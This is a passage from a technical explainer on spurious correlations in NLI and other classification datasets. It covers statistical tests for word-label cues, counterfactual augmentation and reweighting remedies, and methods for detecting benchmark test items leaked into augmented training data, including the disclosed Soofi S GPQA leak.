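z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p is the label's share among those examples, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. z is the difference between p and p₀ in standard errors.

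Suppose a word appears in 400 examples, and 45% of them are contradictions. If the dataset has three equally common labels, p₀ is one third. The observed share exceeds p₀ by 0.117 and the standard error is 0.0236, so z is about 4.9. For a word chosen in advance, this would be strong evidence of a link between the word and the label, because z exceeds 2.3 only 1% of the time for an unrelated word.

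But developers usually test every word, and some will score highly by luck. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) ran the test on about 28,000 words in SNLI. At the 1% level, around 280 unrelated words would have passed, so they applied the standard Bonferroni correction, dividing the 1% by the number of words. This raises the threshold to just under 5, which the word in the example narrowly misses.

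Suppose the developer copies every example ten times. The word then appears in 4,000 examples, 45% of them still contradictions, and z rises to about 15.7. This is well above the threshold, but the developer has no new evidence. The formula assumes independent observations, which copies are not. Paraphrases have the same problem to a lesser degree. The developer should therefore count source items, for example by drawing one version of each at random before running the test. Xu and Gao similarly resample whole tasks instead of single logs when they calculate margins of error.

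Even with independent examples, z depends on both the strength of a link and the amount of data. A word that appears in 40,000 examples reaches the same z of 4.9 if only 34.5% of them are contradictions. To see whether augmentation strengthened a cue, the developer should compare p before and after. In the invented dataset, p for "not" rose from 75% to 88%.

Weak links between common words and labels can still affect a model's predictions. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z for neutral hypotheses, and "there" had the highest for entailment. Gardner and colleagues gave a model fine-tuned on SNLI single words as the entire input. On average, the model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word was among the 50 with the highest z for that label than when it was among the 50 with the lowest. For a model fine-tuned on the much smaller RTE dataset, the difference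 was about 2 points. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

A cue can be a phrase as well as a single word. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) searched SNLI's hypotheses for combinations of up to three words, allowing gaps between them, and kept only those that occurred at least 50 times. Of the hypotheses containing "video games", 85.2% were contradictions. A classifier using these phrases labeled 64.4% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 60.2% for one using single words. Developers who have used a generator should search for phrases too, because machine-written text tends to repeat stock phrases.

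### Which correlations are artefacts

Gardner and colleagues base their test on a strong assumption about language. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as a word, carries any information about the label by itself, so they treat every link between a single word and a label as spurious. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a negative review, perhaps after "not" or as sarcasm, so the word alone should not decide the answer.

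The researchers also explain why such links are hard to avoid. They imagine a writer who starts with unbiased examples of a two-label task but discards some of those in which a certain word appears with the less expected label. If the writer discards a share r of them, the remaining examples with that word have the more expected label with probability 1/(2 − r). This is 50% if the writer discards none and 67% if the writer discards half. Writing more examples in the same way leaves the percentage unchanged and only makes the bias easier to detect. The same should hold for a language model, so generating another 100,000 examples with the same instructions will not remove its biases.

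Eisenstein (2022) objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that some of these links are legitimate. In a set of restaurant reviews, for example, both "pizza" and "amazing" may be linked to positive sentiment. Replacing "pizza" with another food usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The link with "pizza" is also much more likely to fail on new data, because reviewers who dislike pizza are easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Eisenstein shows with a small artificial grammar that words carry no information about the label only if negation and sentiment are perfectly balanced, which they almost never are in real text. A high z is therefore a reason to examine a word, but someone who knows the task has to decide whether its link to the label is an artefact.

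The two sides have partly different goals. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting real film reviews, but not that relying on it shows a machine understands how people express sentiment. A developer who only needs to sort reviews can leave the link between "amazing" and positive labels in the data, but one who wants to claim better understanding needs test items in which the word appears in negative reviews.

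"Not" is a harder case than "pizza" or "amazing". Removing it from a hypothesis often changes the correct label, so an NLI model has to use it, even though its presence alone should not settle the answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which the label depends on, are the more common kind in language tasks. Training a model to ignore them would make it worse. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) describes a similar dilemma for developers who try to even out every correlation, because too little balancing leaves artefacts in the data and too much removes useful information.

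### Searching for patterns with UNMASK

Word and phrase counts miss patterns such as "the hypothesis is much longer than the premise". *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses language models to search for such patterns automatically, then tests whether a trained classifier relies on them.

The researchers gave GPT-4o 5,000 training pairs from MultiNLI in batches of 40, without the labels. For each batch, GPT-4o proposed up to five surface patterns, each with a line of code that returns "true" or "false" for any pair. For example, one line checks whether the two sentences share more than two words. A second model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty lines. After removing duplicates and code that did not work, the researchers had 172 of the 625 proposals left.

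The researchers then tested all 172 patterns on the 5,000 pairs for links with the labels. A link had to hold in one part of the data (70%), after a correction for the number of tests, and again in the remaining 30%. Its odds ratio also had to be at least 1.5. For example, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contained a negation word as when it didn't. They then merged patterns that tended to occur together and kept the ten with the best scores.

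These steps need only the data, but the remaining ones need a trained model. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI. For all ten patterns, both models predicted the wrong label more often when the pattern pointed to it than when the pattern was absent. This could still have had other causes, so they used GPT-4o to rewrite pairs, removing each pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labeled the new pair without being given the expected answer. They concluded that the classifier relied on a pattern if removing it lowered the probability of the linked label by more than 3 points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

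BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The three patterns with the largest effects all measured shared words, and removing those words lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points. A full run cost about $10 in language model fees.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10, combined a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. It failed the test on both classifiers, which the researchers take as a sign that a strong link in the data need not affect a model. However, they had only 27 usable pairs for this pattern, and the average fall of about 7 points was similar to the falls for some patterns that passed. The test was probably too small to show whether the pattern affected the classifiers.

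The edits can also be flawed. A human reviewer agreed that the label was still correct in 45 of 50 edited NLI pairs. In the paper's example, a hypothesis states that "neither" Hindu "nor" Buddhist temples may be pagodas because "no one" knows how to build them. The edited version states that the temples "cannot" take this form. The code counts the negation as removed because its word list contains "can't" but not "cannot". A classifier that relies on negation would still react to "cannot", so such an edit could hide that reliance.

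The method found no shortcuts among the 13 patterns it tested on two sentiment datasets. Words such as "terrible" and "superb" were strongly linked to the labels of film reviews, but removing them while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's predictions by less than 1 point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words express what the task measures. The result comes from a single training run per dataset.

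On a dataset of toxic comments, both classifiers relied on all ten patterns. Six contained words for religious, racial or sexual groups, and relying on such words is a well-known and harmful shortcut. But the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are often the reason a comment is toxic. UNMASK can show that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person has to decide whether that dependence is appropriate.

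The method's success on MultiNLI is also less impressive because researchers have written about that dataset's artefacts since 2018, so GPT-4o may have learned about them in training. The study did not test the method on augmented data, where the artefacts would be new. The method can also find only cues that a line of code can express, so it would miss cues such as topic and the formal or casual style that misled BERT in earlier experiments.

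### When the checks find nothing

When a partial-input baseline scores no better than guessing, it rules out only shortcuts within the part of the input it was given. Feng and colleagues showed this with a dataset that passes the check but is still trivial to solve. They added a code letter to each premise and each hypothesis. An A in the premise and a B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. With other premise letters, B, D and F stood for different labels, so a classifier given only the premise or only the hypothesis cannot use the code. A model given both sentences can reach 100% accuracy from the letters alone.

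Real data contain milder versions of this. When Feng and colleagues also gave a hypothesis-only classifier the last noun of each SNLI premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, and it correctly labeled 15% of the pairs it had previously misclassified. One of these pairs had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and a premise ending in "camera". The most similar training examples described children smiling at a camera and were labeled "contradiction".

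Shared words are also a cue that can't be found in either sentence by itself. A hypothesis-only baseline alone on MultiNLI would have missed the patterns with the largest effects in the UNMASK study. It is therefore worth training another classifier on only the number of shared words and the lengths of the two sentences. Xin's check of GooseReason-0.7M has a similar limitation, because a classifier that uses only surface statistics cannot detect cues in the content.

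A model does not necessarily use every cue in its training data. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI, where a hypothesis-only version scored 70% and the full model 91%. They then rewrote 300 premises so that the same hypotheses needed different labels. The full model got about 73% of these pairs right, which it could not have done by reading only the hypothesis. But it got only 42% right when the label changed from neutral to entailment, so the cues still affected its predictions.

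Fine-tuning on data with a near-perfect cue carries a greater risk. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on the agent logs in which reasoning text stopped at the error, and both found the faulty step almost every time. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was, accuracy fell by 98 to 99 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 31 to 36 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the same change lowered the larger model's accuracy by only 4.5 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on these logs, lost 4 and 9 points.

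## Adding counterexamples to remove a shortcut

Augmentation can also weaken a shortcut once a developer has found it. The usual method is to add counterfactual examples that contain the cue but have a different label.

### How balancing makes a cue useless

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) includes a pair with the premise "A woman is cutting something with scissors" and the hypothesis "A woman uses a tool", labeled as entailment. An editor changed the premise to "A woman is reading something about scissors" and kept the hypothesis, which made the pair a contradiction. From the original pair, a model could learn to associate vague words like "tool" with entailment. When the training data includes both pairs, the model can no longer predict their labels from the hypothesis alone and has to use the premise.

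In the invented dataset, the word "not" appears in 300 contradictions and 100 entailments. Suppose the developer adds a copy of each of these 400 pairs, with the premise edited so that the label flips. The dataset then has 400 contradictions and 400 entailments with "not", and the chance of contradiction given "not" falls from 75% to 50%. During training, these contradictions and entailments now push the model's use of the word equally in opposite directions. The word is still in the data, so the model can learn how it changes the meaning of a sentence. A slight imbalance remains among the pairs without "not", 56% of which are entailments. Adding flipped copies of all 2,000 original pairs would remove that imbalance too.

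### Evidence that it works

Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to edit 2,500 SNLI pairs. For each pair, workers revised the premise to fit each of the two other labels, and separately did the same with the hypothesis. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT separately on two sets of about 8,300 pairs, one all original and the other mostly revised. They also trained a simpler hypothesis-only classifier on each set.

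| Accuracy (%) | Original pairs only | Original and revised pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT on SNLI | 77.8 | 73.5 |
| BERT on revised hypotheses | 66.1 | 69.6 |
| BERT on revised premises | 44.6 | 64.6 |
| Hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI | 60.2 | 44.0 |

The revised pairs made BERT much better at detecting a changed premise and SNLI's labels much harder to learn from the hypothesis alone. The 4-point loss on SNLI is partly to be expected from a model that no longer relies on cues that work there.

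The revised test pairs came from the same workers as the revised training pairs, so results on other data are more convincing. Kaushik and colleagues also had workers reverse the sentiment of 1,700 film reviews. Workers had no reason to change words like "romantic" or "horror", so these words ended up in both positive and negative reviews. Compared with training on 3,400 original reviews, training BERT on the 1,700 originals and their revisions raised accuracy from 80.0 to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3 to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3 to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

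Adding counterexamples also helps with newer models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether preference models, which score chatbot answers in place of human judges, overvalued five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In a sample of the training data for four of these models, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, so a model could learn to reward lists themselves.

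The researchers added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was the worse one. They then tested the models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. After the extra training, the models still disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall performance on RewardBench, a general test of preference models, held steady.

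### Why narrow edits can fail

Later results for NLI were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that counterfactual pairs were no more useful than the same number of ordinary pairs and could make models less robust on difficult tests. If editing an old pair takes a worker as long as writing a new one, there is little reason to pay for the edits as training data.

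Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace the problem to the balancing itself, which makes every unedited word look irrelevant, including words that matter to the task. In their example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis says that the two children are eating something, and an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to create a contradiction. Every other word in the hypothesis, including "two", now appears once under each label. A model trained on many such edits can learn that only verbs matter, and may then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three". They use a simplified linear model to show that augmentation does more harm than good if the edits leave out too many of the relevant features.

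They confirmed this with RoBERTa, using 1,400 examples in each training set. The model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for the model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs. On edits involving negation, the insertion-trained model did worse, scoring 55.0% compared with 69.3%. Mixing more kinds of edits while keeping the number of examples fixed improved accuracy on MultiNLI. Adding more examples from the same workers helped less, and beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI pairs worked better.

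The edits also strengthened two known cues. Hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions more often in the counterfactual data than in the original pairs, and pairs that shared nearly all their words were entailments more often. Joshi and He tested models on MultiNLI pairs that were not contradictions but had a negation word in the hypothesis. Accuracy was 55.7% after counterfactual training and 63.3% after ordinary training. Editing hypotheses can leave words unbalanced across labels because an editor who needs a contradiction can insert "not". Editing only the premise guarantees that the words in the hypothesis are balanced, but the new premises may contain their own cues.

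### Recent methods

Language models have since made edits cheap, but this doesn't answer the objection about variety. In *CoBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) try to produce more varied examples and counter several biases at once. A language model first breaks each text into short subject-predicate-object statements. Several classifiers, all trained on the original data, then vote on which words matter. The method treats a word as relevant to the task if most classifiers rely on it, and as a possible shortcut if only a minority do. The language model changes the statements with relevant words to fit a new label and keeps those with suspect words. The method also swaps gendered words and shuffles or drops some of the remaining statements, and the language model turns the result back into text.

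The vote can fail because classifiers trained on the same data may all learn the same shortcut. The method would then treat "not" in SNLI as relevant. Developers can add shortcuts to the list of suspect words by hand, but only those they have already found.

With CoBA, BERT's reported accuracy rose from 52.3 to 87.2% on the film reviews revised by Kaushik and colleagues' workers, and from 70.2 to 75.8% on the revised SNLI pairs. However, Kaushik and colleagues' BERT models scored 82 to 88% on revised reviews without counterfactual training. The two papers may have set up the test differently, but the 52.3% baseline seems too low, so the 35-point gain is probably inflated. AutoCAD, an older automatic method, came within about a point of CoBA on both tests.

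Another comparison suggests that variety explains part of CoBA's benefit. The researchers trained on one set of film reviews and tested on another, scoring the results on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation. CoBA raised the score from 63.2 to 83.2, but ordinary ChatGPT paraphrases, which keep the original label, raised it to 83.0. The evidence on gender bias is clearer. On two tests where 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences, BERT scored 58.6 and 59.7 after further training on film reviews alone, and 51.4 and 52.0 with CoBA's examples added. Jin and colleagues warn that reducing text to short statements loses detail and may create new spurious patterns.

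In December 2025, Christopher Román Jaimes took a more targeted approach in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. He ranked two-word phrases in SNLI's hypotheses by multiplying the logarithm of a phrase's count under a label by the logarithm of how many times more likely the phrase made that label. This put "nobody is" at the top for contradiction, ahead of common but uninformative phrases such as "in the". GPT-5 mini then rewrote the premises of 14,631 pairs containing high-ranking phrases to change their labels. A rewritten pair stayed in the data only if both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved it.

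Román Jaimes took ELECTRA-Small, already trained on SNLI, and trained it further on the original pairs and their counterfactuals. In another version of the experiment, he added an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, drawn afresh for each pass through the data. The test set had 468 original pairs and their 468 counterfactuals. Consistency is the share of original pairs for which the model classified both the original and its counterfactual correctly.

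| | SNLI accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 89.4 | 63.5 |
| Counterfactuals and their originals | 84.1 | 81.0 |
| The same plus ordinary pairs | 88.4 | 81.0 |

The ordinary pairs prevented most of the loss on SNLI without reducing consistency, which makes mixing them in an easy precaution.

In the new test set, the probability of contradiction given "nobody is" fell from 1.00 to 0.50. Román Jaimes calls this chance level, but NLI has three labels, and the phrase still rules out neutral because every pair containing it is now a contradiction or an entailment. Phrases typical of neutral hypotheses remain even more informative, since half of the pairs containing them are still neutral, compared with only a sixth of the whole set. A hypothesis-only classifier accordingly scored 49.3%, above the majority baseline of 41.7%. Removing the cue completely would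 require a version of each pair for all three labels, as in Kaushik and colleagues' data.

*InterpoLated Learning* is a method that adds no text at all. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train a very small model, which tends to rely on shortcuts. They assume that a shortcut works for the examples it gets right and fails for those it gets wrong. While training the main model, they pair each easy example x with a random hard example x′ that has the same label, and mix the model's internal representations of the two:

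z = (1 − λ) f(x) + λ f(x′)

Here f(x) is the list of numbers the model computes for x before choosing a label, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. For example, an entailment pair whose sentences share most of their words might be mixed with one whose sentences share few. The mixture z keeps the label "entailment" but has a weaker signal of shared words, so the model must also use whatever else the two pairs have in common.

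After this training on MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 75.6%, averaged over five runs. In HANS, two sentences can share many words without one entailing the other. Accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.6%. Other researchers had already built HANS, so the gain cannot come from a resemblance between the method and the test. The method also helped larger models, up to one with 3 billion parameters, and training took five hours instead of four.

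Mislabeled examples are a risk because the small model will also fail on them, and the method will treat them as valuable hard cases. When Korakakis and colleagues corrupted 5% of the training labels, the method's accuracy on MultiNLI fell to 64.8%. Ordinary training did worse, at 41.8%, but such a steep fall from so little noise is surprising and makes the comparison hard to interpret.

### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

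Real data usually contain several cues, and a model that can no longer use one may turn to another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) clearly demonstrates this with a dataset of images in which a model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears against a city or country background, beside a typical city or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both mismatch in only 0.25% of the images.

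The researchers compared ordinary training with several remedies, including GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the groups of examples on which the model does worst. GroupDRO requires a group label for each image. The table shows how many points accuracy fell, relative to images with the usual mix, when one or both cues were misleading.

| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
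|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, told about backgrounds | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, told about objects | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, told about both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Fixing one shortcut more than doubled the model's reliance on the other. The images that received extra weight had unusual backgrounds, but the object still matched the car in 95% of them, so the model learned to rely less on the background and more on the object. Something similar could happen in NLI if most of the added entailments with "not" also repeat words from the premise, because the model would learn to treat shared words as a sign of entailment.

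Methods that find hard examples automatically had the same problem. One of them, JTT, gives extra weight to examples that a briefly trained model gets wrong. After one pass through the data, that model relied mostly on backgrounds, and JTT halved the loss from misleading backgrounds but slightly increased the loss from misleading objects. After two passes, the pattern reversed. *InterpoLated Learning* also uses another model's mistakes to find hard examples, so it may have the same weakness.

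Li and colleagues did better with a separate final layer for each kind of augmentation, plus a classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. Accuracy fell by only 2.1 points with a misleading background, 2.7 with a misleading object and 5.9 with both. However, the developer has to know every shortcut in advance.

The evidence for text is weaker. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that removing one cue can push a model towards a stronger one. It tests its remedy on NLI, but the experiment behind the warning again used images. *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (Cheng, Ge and Liu, 2022) studied social biases in toxicity classifiers and in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Reducing gender bias in a toxicity classifier also reduced its racial and religious biases, but in other cases reducing one bias made another worse.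 In NLI, the closest evidence is Joshi and He's finding that counterfactual data increased reliance on negation. None of these studies ran the direct test, which is to plant two cues in text and remove only one. A developer should still repeat the checks for all known cues after a repair, including those the repair did not target.

### Choosing a remedy

Instead of adding counterexamples, a developer can remove some of the examples that support the cue or give them less weight. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train a model that sees only the cue and use its predictions to reduce the influence of the examples it finds easy. One simple version weights each example by one minus the probability that such a model gives the correct label. In the invented dataset, this means a weight of 0.25 for contradictions with "not"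 and 0.75 for entailments with "not". All three remedies balance the cue:

| Remedy | Contradictions with "not" | Entailments with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100 |
| Add a counterexample for each pair | 400 | 400 |
| Remove 200 contradictions | 100 | 100 |
| Reweight | 300 × 0.25 = 75 | 100 × 0.75 = 75 |

Removing or reweighting examples introduces no new text, so it cannot add a generator's artifacts. But both methods only work if the data already contain enough natural counterexamples. All 1,784 SNLI hypotheses with "nobody is" are contradictions, so balancing by removal would delete them all, and the weighting rule would reduce their influence to zero. Only new examples can show the model an entailment that contains the phrase. Adding counterexamples therefore makes most sense when a cue predicts the label almost perfectly, and reweighting when the data already contain many exceptions.

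Removing examples can also greatly reduce accuracy when there are several cues. In the car dataset, one method discarded images until all combinations of car, background and object were equally common. This nearly eliminated both shortcuts, but accuracy on images with the usual mix fell from 97.6% to 71.1%, probably because so few images were left.

Reweighting usually requires the developer to identify the cue first, and *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that finding every bias in a large dataset by hand is slow and costly. If the cues are unknown, the developer can use a different training method, such as *InterpoLated Learning*, as long as the labels are reliable and the developer controls the training code. Many commercial fine-tuning services accept only data, so developers who use them are limited to adding or removing examples.

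Published rankings are of limited help in choosing a method. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best of 22 methods on one image benchmark was second-worst on another. The version of MultiNLI used to compare such methods failed one of their validity tests, because its rankings agreed no more closely with those of similar benchmarks than with those of dissimilar ones. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most like one's own problem.

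The source of the test examples affects how well any remedy appears to work. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) compared machine-written and human-written counterfactuals as training data for sentiment classifiers. The machine-written ones gave better results on most datasets from other sources, but the human-written ones did better on human-written counterfactual tests, perhaps because the training and test examples resembled each other. Román Jaimes's results are open to the same doubt, because GPT-5 mini wrote both the training and test counterfactuals under the same instructions. One of its edits turned a neutral pair into a contradiction by adding "alone" to the premise. A model that learned to treat "alone" as a sign of contradiction would score higher on that test, but it would only have replaced one shortcut with another. A higher score on a test set from the same generator as the training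 counterfactuals therefore doesn't confirm that the remedy worked.

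## Checking augmented data for leaked test items

To look for leakage, a developer needs the training data, the questions of every benchmark on which they plan to report a score, and a record of where each training example came from. Searching the training text can find test questions that leaked into it. The search does not reveal leaks that come inside a model, either the teacher that writes the new examples or the base model that the developer fine-tunes.

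### How test items enter the training text

The simplest leak occurs when a developer augments the data before splitting it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled questions, adds five paraphrases of each, and then sets aside a random tenth of the 6,000 examples as a test set. A test example has no counterpart in the training data only if the other five versions of its question also landed in the test set. The chance of that is about 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so practically every test example has a counterpart in the training data. The developer should split the original questions first and augment only the training part. If the data are already augmented, the developer can keep all versions of a question in the same part of the split, provided each example still has an identifier for its source question.

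The seed data, the examples that augmentation starts from, may already contain test items. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in one of the datasets used to train Olmo 3. Olmo's developers had reported scores on that benchmark and have since fixed the error. Anyone who paraphrased the dataset before the fix would have produced reworded copies of the puzzles, which are harder to find than exact copies.

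A generator can also produce test items when its seed data contains none. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's programming problems in CodeAlpaca, a dataset written by GPT-3.5. They take this as a sign that machine-written data can unintentionally leak test items.

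### The Soofi S leak

The developers of Soofi S paraphrased and translated test items from GPQA because their software treated the benchmark's only file as a training set. They trained the model between March and May 2026, and the leak happened during annealing, a late phase of pretraining in which the learning rate falls and developers use their best data. QA-base, the dataset of paraphrased benchmark questions, made up about 0.05% of the data pool for that phase, and the GPQA items were only part of QA-base.

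After outsiders reported the leak, the developers audited every source in QA-base. According to their revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, the same fault affected four benchmarks: GPQA, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. The developers had reported scores only on GPQA, but disclosed the other three so that nobody would take Soofi S's results on them at face value.

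The developers withdrew the GPQA-Diamond score, which had risen by 11.1 points during annealing, and the score on a German version of the benchmark. They recalculated the average scores without GPQA for every model in their comparison and withdrew a group of held-out benchmarks that had included it. They also published a corrected QA-base. To measure how much of the gain came from the leak, they would have to repeat the annealing phase without the leaked items, and that phase processed about 6.6 trillion tokens.

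The developers have added two safeguards meant to prevent another leak. They check each source against a list of the portions actually intended for training, based on the benchmark's original publication. They also screen the final data for word sequences that appear in their benchmarks. The list addresses the cause of the leak, but the screening would probably have missed many of the leaked items because paraphrasing breaks up long word sequences.

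Screening also requires an exact list of what to search for. Hugging Face's *smollm3 evaluation datasets* is a public example that specifies which subset and column of each benchmark to use. It lists all 57 subsets of one benchmark but only the Diamond subset of GPQA, so a developer who wants to report a score on the full GPQA benchmark would have to extend the search.

### Tracing datasets to their sources

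Most developers take their seed data from public datasets, which are often built from other public datasets. Test items that leak into any dataset in this chain can reach the developer's data. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses language models to trace such chains. The models read a dataset's description and follow its links to papers, code and blog posts. They record each source dataset, how the new dataset uses it, the passage that supports the connection, and a confidence rating. Another model merges different names for the same dataset and discards poorly supported connections, and people review the uncertain ones. The process then repeats for each source.

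Starting from 70 highly ranked datasets, the project found 411 datasets connected by 941 links. The chains were longest in mathematics, where they averaged about five steps and one reached eleven, which is further than many developers would trace by hand.

Some of the chains led to benchmarks. The mathematics dataset Big-Math-RL-Verified draws on the benchmark Omni-MATH, and the programming dataset DeepCoder-Preview includes LiveCodeBench. Developers often use popular datasets like these as seeds, so the test questions pass into further datasets whose users may not know of the original benchmark. *OpenDataArena* also runs a leaderboard that scores datasets by how well models perform after training on them. Its benchmarks include Omni-MATH and LiveCodeBench, so a dataset could rank higher because it contains test questions.

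A link shows that one dataset used another, but not which questions it took. Many benchmarks have a legitimate training portion, and some developers remove test items or use only questions from before a certain date, so someone still has to check the files. The method also depends on honest and complete documentation. It would have shown that QA-base used GPQA, which should raise suspicion because GPQA has no training portion. It would not have linked CodeAlpaca to HumanEval if GPT-3.5 produced the HumanEval problems without being given them.

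### Searching the text for test items

The oldest method looks for sequences of words or characters that occur in both the training data and the test. GPT-3's developers searched for 13 consecutive words, and GPT-4's for 50 consecutive characters. The method is fast and finds exact copies, but it misses lightly reworded ones. In an example from Yang and colleagues, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" becomes "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and the rest of the problem changes in the same way. A search for ten consecutive words finds no match. The method can also match two different algebra questions just because they share the answer options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True".

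Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on reworded questions from MMLU's test set for 16 passes through the data. Its accuracy on the original questions rose from 45.3% to 88.5%, although the training data contained no matching word sequences. When they translated the questions and answer options into Chinese instead, accuracy still reached 74.3%. These are extreme cases because the model trained only on test items, whereas a real dataset would contain far more unrelated material. Still, they show that finding no matches in a word-sequence search is weak evidence that a dataset is free of test items. More recently, Spiesberger and colleagues found that no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates they had identified.

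Embedding search compares texts by meaning instead of wording. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer then looks for training examples whose embeddings are close to a test item's. This can find paraphrases, and also translations if the embedding model handles both languages. Choosing a similarity threshold is difficult because different questions about the same period of history also have similar embeddings. In the data that Spiesberger and colleagues examined, 60 to 85% of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 (where 1 is the maximum) were duplicates. A developer who removed everything above that threshold would therefore delete some harmless examples and still miss duplicates below it.

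In the method Yang and colleagues proposed, an embedding search retrieves the training examples closest to each test item, and GPT-4 then judges whether each pair is the same question. Checking more candidates can reveal many more duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the single closest training example was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the programming problems from CodeForces, but when they checked the 100 closest examples in each of five training datasets, they found a duplicate for 75.9%.

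Spiesberger and colleagues also checked their judge, a Gemini model, against their own labels for 190 pairs. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled equivalent or identical. It did worse when one problem was only part of the other, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for the programming benchmark MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs.

Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when duplicates are rare. Suppose an embedding search returns 10,000 pairs, of which 100 are duplicates. A judge with the rates above would find about 96 of them but could also flag up to 545 of the other 9,900 pairs, so as many as 85% of the flagged pairs would not be duplicates. This hardly matters to a developer cleaning a large training set, because removing a few hundred harmless examples does little damage. But someone estimating how badly another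 developer's data are contaminated needs a second check. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model review the flagged pairs.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences | Exact or nearly exact copies | Paraphrases and translations | Different questions with the same answer options |
| Embedding search | Many paraphrases, and translations with a multilingual model | Duplicates below the similarity threshold | Questions on the same topic |
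| Embedding search with a model as judge | Most equivalent questions among the candidates | Duplicates that the search did not retrieve, and some partial overlaps | Few per hundred pairs, but many in total when duplicates are rare |
| Tracing sources | Documented use of a benchmark, however its items were reworded | Undocumented sources and test items that a generator wrote unprompted | Benchmarks from which only the training portion was used |

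Mehta's *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2026) compared several methods for detecting leaked test items on 450 benchmark questions. Matching shared word sequences had an F1 score of 0.93 on exact copies but 0.40 on paraphrases, while Yang and colleagues' method scored 0.78 on exact copies and 0.81 on paraphrases. This fits the other evidence, but the exact numbers deserve little weight because the study is small and gives conflicting figures for the best existing method on a harder kind of leak.

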